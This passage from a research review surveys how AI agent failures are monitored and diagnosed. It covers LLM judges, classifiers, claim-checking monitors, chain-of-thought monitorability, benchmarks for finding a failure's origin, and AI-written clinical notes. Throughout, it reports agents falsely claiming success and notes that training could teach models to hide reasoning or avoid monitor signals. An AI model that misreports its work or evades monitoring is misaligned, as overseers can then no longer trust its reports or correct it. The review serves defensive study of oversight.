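| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

This is a rare test that separates the agent's words from the tools' output. Four of the five judges did better without the closing message, and three did better without any of the agent's prose. With about 200 runs in each comparison, a difference of a few hundredths could be due to chance. But the agent's narrative gave these judges no advantage, and some of them probably did worse because of it.

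The judges seem to have treated confidence as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs that ended in confident claims 0.27 to 0.36 closer to "completed" than runs that ended in admissions of failure. Part of that gap is reasonable, since an agent that admits failure has usually failed, but the judges were wrong to treat a claim of success as equally informative. Giving Sonnet the benchmark's own description of the correct outcome didn't solve the problem (0.632), so it mostly didn't use that description to check the agent's claims.

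Simple classifiers that Advani trained on counts of words and word pairs in the closing message did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks not in the training data. A neural network with 184 million parameters was no better than a linear model. The classifier can learn from labelled failures that certain confident phrases go with missing refunds, whereas a judge has to accept those phrases or check them.

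However, the paper's most striking comparison is unfair to the judges. When each method flags 10% of runs for review, the classifier reportedly catches 72% of the false successes and the best judge 13%. But the reported precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and nearly half of the judge's. When nearly half of all runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch little more than a fifth of them. The AUROC figures, 0.83 against 0.64, are a fairer comparison.

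Even the 0.83 may come partly from recognizing the type of task. Only 15 of the 616 false successes were in telecom, compared with 3,608 of the 8,146 true successes. A rule that flags every run outside telecom would have an AUROC of 0.71 without using the agent's wording. When Advani trained the classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, they scored only 0.66 to 0.70.

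Every AppWorld run in this test had failed, so the task was to separate failures that the agent reported as successes from failures that it admitted. A classifier that used only the sequence of calls to the apps scored 0.95, while no judge exceeded 0.54. This gap doesn't show that structured telemetry predicts failure better. A judge that correctly called every run a failure would have scored about 0.5, and an operator can separate the two groups by reading the status field. The calls did reveal a useful pattern, which is that agents that falsely reported success had often only read data, such as a list of payments, without making any call that could change something.

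### Checking the claim against the record

That pattern suggests how a false report can help a monitor. Suppose an agent writes "I've refunded £40" but the trace contains no refund call. Comparing the two reveals a failure that neither shows alone, since the message suggests the refund went through and the customer may not have needed one. A deterministic check needs someone to decide in advance what a correct run contains, but here the monitor can tell from the agent's claim what to look for.

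In the CURA study, the stronger agent's claims of success were less reliable in longer runs. They were right 88% of the time when the agent made them within ten steps, but only 41% of the time after more than fifty.

Kumar and colleagues built a monitor, also called CURA, that includes a direct comparison of the agent's words and actions. It searches the agent's working reasoning for 16 patterns of what they call pivot language, such as "different approach" and "going in circles". If the agent announces a change of course and then repeats one of its last three actions, the monitor records a "say-do gap". The idea is sound, and some runs illustrate it well. In one, the agent wrote "I should declare the task as infeasible" and then marked the task as done.

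The say-do gap added almost nothing to prediction. Token and step counts gave an AUROC of 0.794, and adding the say-do gap, the frequency of pivot language and the use of the Escape key raised it to 0.797. The full monitor, which also uses timings and changes on the screen, reached 0.828. Token count alone reached 0.802, and the difference between that and the full monitor could be chance.

CURA was more useful during a run. With false positives limited to 10%, it caught 41% of failures in held-out tests, compared with 34% for a token-based alarm. In a separate calculation on the original runs, it caught 42%, and the median alarm came 31 steps before the end. But it caught none of the failures in media-player and document tasks, where the agent tended to finish quickly and smoothly with a wrong claim. CURA doesn't examine the claim, though comparing it with the record would help most in these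 cases.

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, does examine it. The model splits a report into checkable claims, searches the preceding transcript for evidence on each, and returns a verdict on each claim with the relevant excerpts. Its instructions draw on a classification of 339 claims that agents had later admitted were wrong. More than two-thirds of those claims overstated what the work had achieved. Others got a number wrong, attributed an edit to the wrong page, or presented a guess about a cause as a fact.

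The team tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were right. When the team gave the same model the same records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found only 60%, and 79% of its flags were right. Advani's poor results came from older models that had to give one verdict on a whole run. They don't show a general limit on LLM judges, because a strong model that checks claims one at a time is far harder to mislead.

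However, FaithDetector detects false claims rather than failed runs, and either can occur without the other. One agent in the study correctly created and saved four to-do files but reported 14 pending items instead of ten. An agent could also fail completely and say so, and FaithDetector would correctly raise no alarm. FaithDetector needs the finished report, so it can't warn of a failure in progress, and it needs the contents of tool results, which default telemetry omits.

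Operators can make reports easier to check by prescribing their form. In the tests with visible tool failures, Zhu and colleagues also told the models not to claim anything they hadn't observed, which reduced false reports of success from 22.8% to 9.3%. Requiring four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) reduced them to 0.8%, and the share of useful responses rose from 75% to 99%. The structured format therefore changed the content of the reports as well as their layout. But every task in this benchmark had a failed tool, so the results can't show whether the format would make agents deny real successes. The researchers changed the wording and the layout together, so the fields may not account for all of the improvement.

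Checking a report against tool output works only if the tool output is right. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested six web-browsing agents on ordinary websites and on copies with deliberate faults. In the most damaging type of fault, the site confirmed a change but didn't save it. Of 504 runs with this fault, 70% failed, though some would have failed anyway. If an agent reports "saved" after such a confirmation, its report matches both the site's message and the successful status code in the telemetry, but all three are wrong. To catch the failure, the agent or a monitor would have to reload the page or query the site's database.

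### Is working reasoning better evidence than the report?

The CURA runs suggest that an agent can be more candid in its reasoning than in its later report. Pivot language appeared in 83% of failed runs but also in 45% of successful ones. Failed runs were also 2.4 times as long, so they had more opportunities to contain it. The rate of pivot language alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.76.

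An agent's reasoning can also mislead. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the most false successes in Advani's study, wrote by far the longest reasoning in those runs. It argued that the action should have worked instead of checking the database, and then told the customer that the action had worked.

To measure what reasoning adds, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares how well the same monitor performs when it receives only a model's actions, only its reasoning, or all messages. The models are small and pass each word through the same layers several times. In some of the tasks, the prompt contains a cue that may sway the answer, and the monitor looks for signs that it did. The monitor performed much worse with only the actions than with either of the other inputs. In several examples, as the number of passes grew, the final answer became shorter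 and no longer mentioned the cue, while the reasoning still did.

In these tasks, though, the "action" is a written answer, so a monitor that can't see the reasoning has very little information. An agent's tool calls and their results provide much more, so the advantage of seeing the reasoning may be smaller there. The monitor also had to detect whether a cue influenced an answer, which is a different task from detecting that a run is failing.

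Any value that written reasoning adds to failure prediction today may not last. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews the evidence on "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. If developers penalize certain content in this reasoning during training, a model may learn to omit it while behaving as before. Models can also come to need less written reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and a much larger set of tasks that the model can complete without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, though still legible.

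Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish comparisons of monitors with and without access to a model's reasoning, but that their tasks and measures differ too much to compare the companies. The comparisons mostly concern harmful behaviour. Training that teaches models to hide their intentions may matter less for ordinary failures, such as misreading an order list, because these involve no concealment. But if a model writes down less of its reasoning, a monitor has less to read in either case.

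Training also affects the final reports. Smyth and colleagues suspect that it rewards models for appearing to finish the task, because a convincing report is easier to score than the work behind it. They have not tested this, but OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

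The same problem could arise with any monitor that relies on the agent's words. Kumar and colleagues advise developers never to train an agent against its own monitor, because the agent could learn to avoid pivot language and keep its runs short without failing less often.

### Copied and machine-written clinical notes

The contrast between a trained witness and a self-reporting agent makes clinical notes look better than they are, because clinicians don't write all of their text from scratch. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) traced the origin of every character in 60,127 progress notes from one US intensive care unit. In notes by resident doctors, 50% of the text was copied, 34% came from templates, and the doctors typed or dictated only 16%. The copied share grew from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022.

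The team then compared the copied text in 173 residents' notes with orders, medication records and scans, and found at least one error in 86% of them. Most of the 521 errors were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving. Another 11% were statements that were no longer true, and these were more common in notes with more copied text. One note still described a patient as improving and coming off a heart drug, though the patient had since worsened and restarted it.

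Outdated text is particularly harmful in an early warning system because it makes a deteriorating patient look the same as the day before. Martin-Loeches and Cai point out that even a recent timestamp doesn't prevent this, since a note available at 16:00 may describe an assessment made at 09:00. They suggest that a model should give duplicated notes less weight or make no prediction from them, and that researchers should report how often it abstains.

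Hospitals now also use AI scribes, which draft a note from a recording of the consultation. Unlike an agent that writes its own record, a scribe describes a conversation between other people, and a clinician is supposed to check and sign the draft. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes by three commercial scribes and found that between 28% and 97% contained a verified failure, depending on how strict the standard was. In one consultation, the clinician explicitly withdrew a treatment, but two of the scribes recorded it as given.

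Scribes also change what a note contains. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found less copied text in AI-assisted emergency department notes, which should reduce outdated statements, but the study didn't check the notes' accuracy. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, the scribe's notes were mostly longer than the doctors' own but recorded fewer symptom variables, partly because doctors didn't say enough of their examination findings aloud. Those unspoken findings are the kind of bedside observation that gives notes an advantage over measurements.

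Direct evidence on prediction is scarce. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, cite a 2022 study in which redundant text in notes made clinical prediction models less accurate, but people had written those notes. Their own experiment tested AI-written text, but not prediction. They inserted AI summaries of earlier notes into the records of 300 intensive care patients and had a language model write an account of each hospital stay. The accounts were rated 0.47 points less accurate on a five-point scale when the summaries made up half of the record than when copied human text of the same length replaced them.

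The loss was modest and came from what the summaries contained or left out, not from machine wording. When a language model rephrased copied notes without changing their content, the accounts were no worse.

Liu and colleagues also inserted a diagnosis that the record didn't support, worded as a possibility. The main model repeated it in 16% to 25% of its accounts, nearly always still worded as a possibility, and the usual quality scores didn't reflect the change. A sepsis model that counts mentions of infection could easily give more weight to such a phrase than a human reader would.

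*Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* warns that scribe errors could spread into predictive models, and cites the poor performance of Epic's first sepsis model as a precedent. That model used structured data, so its performance is weak evidence about notes. None of these studies tested sepsis prediction on AI-written notes. Amrollahi's and Qin's teams measured their intensive care gains on MIMIC-III, whose notes predate AI scribes, so the gains may not hold in a hospital where software drafts the notes.

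## Which records show where a failure began, and do summaries keep that information?

A record can show where a failure began only if it contains the faulty decision and enough context to recognize it as faulty. Ordinary telemetry usually lacks both. In a controlled test on simulated runs, five language models detected nearly every failure from OpenTelemetry-style fields but almost never found its origin. With the full record, the best two models found the origin 97% of the time. Scores were much lower on naturally occurring failures than on planted ones, except in very short runs. A much shorter summary can keep the necessary information, but probably only if it includes specific values such as order numbers and dates.

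### A wrong reference that takes effect later

The controlled test is TelemetrySuffBench, in which Zhu and Pu simulate software that handles tickets, documents and orders. Each task is to update one particular record, and every failure follows the same course:

1. The trace includes a registry that lists which record each reference points to. One reference leads to the right record and another to a wrong one, and both are valid.
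2. One of nine components, such as the planner or the memory, selects the wrong reference. This is the origin of the failure, but nothing breaks yet.
3. After some unrelated steps, another component looks up the reference and gets the wrong record.
4. A tool updates that record without any error.
5. A final check compares the result with the task and reports a mismatch.

The agent in the kettle run made the same kind of mistake when it chose A-118, but the shop had no final check to expose it.

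The benchmark contains 216 such failures and 96 clean runs. The five models read six versions of each run and decided from each version whether a fault had occurred and which step introduced it. The table shows the range across models. F1 combines precision and recall in one number.

| Version of the run | What it contains | Detection (F1) | Origin step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything except the answers | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
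| Metadata | Event types, statuses, tool names and arguments, links between events | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
| OpenTelemetry-style | Generic fields that fit the OpenTelemetry conventions | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
| OpenInference-style | The same fields, under a related convention for AI software | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
| Content blanked out | All events and links, without inputs, outputs or tool data | 78.9–100% | at most 0.5% |
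| Structure only | Event types, order, statuses and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |

Detection was easy because the final check leaves an error status in every failed run, and all six versions keep the statuses. The lowest detection scores are no better than the F1 of 82% that a model would get by labeling every run a failure. These results therefore don't show that telemetry can detect silent failures like the kettle run, where no step reports that the outcome is wrong.

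The metadata version includes tool arguments, which an operator of real agents would have to switch on, but they didn't help the models find the origin of the failure. In about 98% of their answers, the models named the step that updated the wrong record, where the mistake took effect. In the kettle run, logged tool arguments would likewise show order A-118 in the attempted cancellation at step 3, but the agent had chosen that order at step 2.

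### The missing piece is a field, not prose

Zhu and Pu also removed one kind of information at a time from the full record, using 144 of the failures.

| Record | Origin step found |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40.3–100% |
| Without the references that components selected | 0% |
| Without the registry and retrieved documents | 9.0–66.0% |
| Without tool inputs and state changes | 81.2–100% |
| Only the selected references, the registry, the identity of each component and the final check | 86.1–100% |
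| The same without the identities | 5.6–61.8% |
| Only tool data, the final check and error statuses | 0% |

The selected reference is a short value in a field, which a log could store without any narrative text. The drop to zero therefore shows that a record must include certain content, but not that the content must be written as prose.

The zero also comes partly from the test's design. The failures come in pairs that differ only in which component selected the wrong reference. Without the field that records this, the two runs in a pair look identical, and no reader could get more than half of them right. The models got none right because nearly all their answers named the later step that looked up the reference. A small follow-up tested a different kind of fault, in which a component accepted evidence it should have questioned. GPT-5.6 Sol found the origin of 23 of 25 failures with the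 full record and none without the decision content, but this test used the same kind of matched design.

The rows that keep the selected references are more informative, because they show that a selected reference is of limited use without both the registry that records where it leads and the name of the component that selected it. Removing the tool inputs and state changes did not hurt the results of four of the five models. Qwen 3.7 Max found 40% of the origins with the full record and at least 81% without this material. Later events seem to have made the origins harder for it to find.

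### Naming a cause without evidence

Some records don't contain enough information to identify a failure's origin, and a useful diagnostic tool should then decline to name one. Zhu and Pu tested whether models would do this, using pairs of runs that had different origins but looked identical to the model. They instructed the models to answer "insufficient evidence" in such cases. In a stricter prompt, they asked the models to rule out every alternative origin before naming one. The table shows how often the models named an origin anyway when the record was otherwise rich in detail.

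| Model | Plain instruction | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

When most of the record was blank, none of the models named an origin under any prompt. Their answers apparently depended on the amount of evidence, so they treated a long, detailed trace as sufficient even when it lacked the one field that mattered. A fluent summary that omits the decisive choice could easily have the same effect.

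The stricter prompt also made the models decline to answer more often when the record did identify the origin. GPT-5.6 Sol declined in 34% of these cases, up from 24%, while the share for Claude Opus 5 rose only from 0% to 0.7%.

### Failures that nobody planted

The simulated runs each have one planted mistake of a known kind, which makes them easier to diagnose than real ones. When Zhu and Pu gave the same five models 218 naturally occurring failures, the models found the decisive step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of them with the full record, and in none with the content blanked out. Zhu and Pu cut each request to 3,000 characters by removing the middle, so even the full record was incomplete.

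*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark built from 220 failed runs of three agent systems. Two of the systems divide the work among several agents, and the third is a coding agent. The logs include what each component received as well as what it produced. Given the full log and the correct answer to the task, a diagnostic agent that could search the log found the decisive step in 30% of cases. Removing only the inputs lowered this to 19%, and leaving only the components' outputs, which included reasoning and tool results, lowered it to 17%.

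A long transcript can still lack the information needed to diagnose a failure. If a component makes a bad choice, the outputs don't show whether it misread the right information or never received it. Rerunning the system from a suspected step, to test whether a change there would have prevented the failure, raised accuracy only to 33%.

Who&When, an older benchmark, contains only outputs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best scores on its 184 failures were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. The step score was low partly because of the models of the time. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on the same failures with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and they named the correct step in 30% to 36% of cases.

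The runs in LongRCA Bench are longer, and their errors are harder to locate. Its 1,140 natural failures average 156 steps, and the median run continues for 48 steps after the error that caused it to fail. The same five methods found that error in only 3% to 13% of cases. In one travel-planning run, an agent recorded nightly room prices as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected a different mistake in the budget but not the room prices.

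People also find it hard to identify the step where a failure began. When two computer science graduate students independently labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step 40% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38% of the time. The correct step also depends on the definition. Who&When defines it as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which in the kettle run is the misreading at step 2. TraceElephant uses the point at which failure became inevitable, which is arguably the recall at step 4, since the agent could have noticed its error when the shop refused the cancellation. So when an exact-match score is 30%, some of the answers marked wrong would have been useful to a developer.

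### Does a list of broken rules help?

An operator can add a structured list of rule violations to the transcript to help find where a failure began. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write rules for each run, based on the tool descriptions, any company policy and the steps so far. Code or another model call then checks each rule. If an agent reports that eleven T-shirts are available, for example, a check counts them in the tool's response. An LLM judge reads the transcript and the list, which includes the evidence for each violation, and names the first failure from which the agent did not recover.

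| Failed runs | Median length | Judge with transcript | With violations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 customer-service runs | 36 steps | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| 44 web and file runs | 33 steps | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| 45 runs from other collections | 10 steps | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| 42 cloud-incident runs | 3 steps | 80.2% | 81.7% |

The gain on the customer-service runs is about five more correct diagnoses out of 39. The gains on the web and incident runs are too small to mean much. The high score for cloud incidents is less impressive because a judge picking one of three steps at random would be right a third of the time.

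A list of violations can also mislead the judge. In one web run, the agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned the rest of its work on that assumption. The list highlighted a safety filter that blocked the agent at step 51, and the judge identified the filter as the cause of the failure. As in the simulated runs, the most visible error resulted from an earlier one, in this case the false assumption about the PDF.

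### Text against execution features

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing text with structured telemetry for finding where natural failures began. RecordRoute is a small trained model that scores each step by its words and character sequences. It learns to rank the step that experts blamed above the other steps of the same run. On TraceElephant, it found the decisive step in 27% of cases. A ranker that used eight features of the execution instead of the text found it in 8.7%, the same as random selection.

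The gap was smaller on another set of 126 natural failures, where text scored 37%, execution features 21% and random selection 12%. Telemetry can therefore sometimes help locate where a failure began, but text did clearly better on both sets. As in the tests of early warning, "text" includes the tool results, so the advantage may not come from the agent's explanations.

RecordRoute scored much higher on planted failures, finding 91% of them, but it may rely partly on how planted errors are worded, because it still found 87% when Duan and colleagues masked the content words. On planted failures from agent systems it had not been trained on, it found 49%, no more than a rule that always picks the last step.

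### Can a judge work from an observer's summary?

A shorter record is useful because full transcripts can be very long. *Graphectory Viewer*, a 2026 paper on visualizing coding runs, measured 3,973 of them and found that they averaged about three million characters. Nobody can read many transcripts of that length, and an LLM judge that rereads the whole run at every step would be very expensive.

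*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) includes the closest test of an observer's summary. An agent based on GPT-5 Mini attempted each of 361 desktop tasks ten times, and a judge picked the run that seemed most likely to have succeeded. Because all ten runs attempted the same task, recognizing hard tasks could not help the judge choose. The table shows how often the chosen run had succeeded.

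| What the judge received for each run | Chosen run succeeded |
|---|---|
| Summary of three to six sentences | 55.0% |
| Screenshots | 56.0% |
| A caption for each screenshot | 56.8% |
| An account of what each action changed | 60.2% |

A single run by this agent succeeded about 50% of the time, so even the short summary helped the judge a little. The step-by-step account was clearly better. A model wrote it by describing how the screen changed after each action. If the agent clicked "Save" and nothing happened, the account could include that, even if the agent continued as though the save had worked. The judge also received the first and last screenshots.

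However, in the screenshot condition, the researchers gave the judge only about five screenshots from each run so that ten runs would fit into its input. The detailed account therefore beat a small sample of screens, and it may still have left out information that was in the full record.

The accounts certainly lost some information. In a separate test with GPT-5 runs, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues examined 12 of the judge's wrong choices and traced eight to errors in the accounts, such as a missing minus sign. The other four involved runs that mixed programming with mouse clicks. The judge tended to choose runs with many described clicks over runs that did the whole job with one script, because the script runs had much shorter accounts.

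According to the paper, writing the accounts cost $0.11 per task and judging ten of them cost $0.03, compared with $0.72 for a single run by the agent. A monitor can also use such accounts during a run. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each new action against a running summary of the earlier ones. Another model writes the summary in parallel, so the summarizing doesn't slow the agent down.

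### Summaries on mobile tasks

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on 931 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. In each run, an agent operated a phone. One judge received the last screen, a list of its buttons and other elements, and a step-by-step summary. Another received up to 48 screenshots. The table shows how often each was right.

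| Judge's model | Last screen only | Last screen and summary | Up to 48 screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 83.8% | 82.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.5% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 82.7% | 86.1% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 87.2% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | not reported | 84.9% | 85.7% |

For four of the five models, the judge with the summary scored within two points of the judge with the screenshots or slightly above it. With GPT-5-mini, it scored eight points lower and did no better than with the last screen alone. The judges also had different instructions, which may account for some of these differences. Judges could tell most outcomes from the last screen alone, so a summary could add little, but the last screen would be a poor guide to where the failure began.

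### When the record leaves out the fault

A short record can omit all evidence of a failure, as *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows. Mohammadi planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk and gave a judge model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault did not change the reply. The judge flagged 34% to 76% of these, but it flagged the original, faultless runs exactly as often because its input was the same. When the same model checked every step, it caught all of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs.

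Any test of summaries should include this comparison, because a judge that flags every run as a failure can seem to detect failures from summaries that contain no trace of them.

A summary can also cause a failure. On long tasks, agent software often replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary so that the agent can continue. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), annotators traced 44 failed runs of such an agent. In one run, the summary listed a payment as $531.00, which didn't match the transactions in the original record, and the agent used the wrong figure in its final sum. In another, the summary added an instruction to report a result, so the agent submitted an answer to a task that required none. A monitor that reads only the summary can't detect either mistake, because the agent's later actions are consistent with the summary.

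### When less text works better

Shorter records can improve a diagnosis if they keep the right part. After RecordRoute predicted which step was decisive, Duan and colleagues used a classifier to name the type of error. On planted failures, the system identified the agent, step and type all correctly in 77% of cases when the classifier received only that step, and in 69% when it received the whole run. The single step typically contained a fifth of the text. When the researchers removed that step's text and kept only the structured fields, the score fell to 44%.

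*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports a similar benefit from reorganizing the record. Judges that read raw runs named the right type of failure 18% to 21% of the time. A system that first converted each run into a structured description of the agent's behaviour did so 42% to 46% of the time, although it also had a separate stage for weighing competing explanations. By contrast, the coarse state summary that mostly lowered FailFast's recall consisted of phases and counts, which are unlikely to contain the decisive value.

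Failure codes are shorter still, and resemble the diagnosis codes in a hospital record. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) reduced 310 runs to labels for 14 types of failure. The labels were useful for comparing models. Failing to check results adequately was the strongest sign of failure, while repeated steps also appeared in more than 90% of one model's successful runs. But a label such as "incorrect verification" doesn't include which value the agent failed to verify, so a developer can't use it to find the faulty step.

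One method tested on LongRCA Bench uses summaries as an index. It divides a long run into segments, summarizes each, and uses the summaries to choose steps that might contain the error. It then retrieves the original text of those steps, along with any earlier instructions the agent was following, and bases its decision on that text. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the method found the exact step in 24% of cases, compared with 13% for the best of the five other methods. With stronger models, it found the exact step in 28% to 32% of a balanced sample of 200 runs. Zhang and colleagues couldn't show which part of the method was responsible for the improvement, but its design limits the damage from a bad summary because the summary doesn't replace the original text.

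COMPOSER-LLM, the sepsis system, also did well with signs extracted from the notes. But doctors already knew which signs were relevant, while an observer summarizing an agent's run often doesn't know which details will matter.

### What a summary has to keep

The results from TelemetrySuffBench suggest what to preserve. A summary should give the value that the agent chose, the step at which it chose it, and the information that shows what the value refers to. It should also include what the user asked for, so that a reader can compare the two. For the kettle run, this could be enough:

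"The customer wanted to cancel the later of two orders. The search returned A-131 (4 May) and A-118 (2 May). At step 2, the agent chose A-118. The shop refused to cancel it, so at step 4 the agent recalled the parcel."

This is much shorter than the transcript, but it contains the mistake and the dates that reveal it. A summary containing only "The agent recalled a parcel due the next day" would be enough to detect the failure but not to find where it began. Software could copy the order numbers and dates from the tool calls and results, which would avoid errors like the missing minus sign. Links to the original steps would let a judge or a developer check the rest.

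Nobody has tested such summaries on natural failures, and they best suit mistakes that leave a wrong value to preserve. All the main failures in the benchmark are of this kind, because they involve a wrong choice between two valid records. Most of the failures in Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service runs were omissions, which leave no such value. A summary can accurately describe everything the agent did and still leave an omission undetectable. To expose it, the observer would have to list what the customer asked for and mark which parts the agent never attempted.
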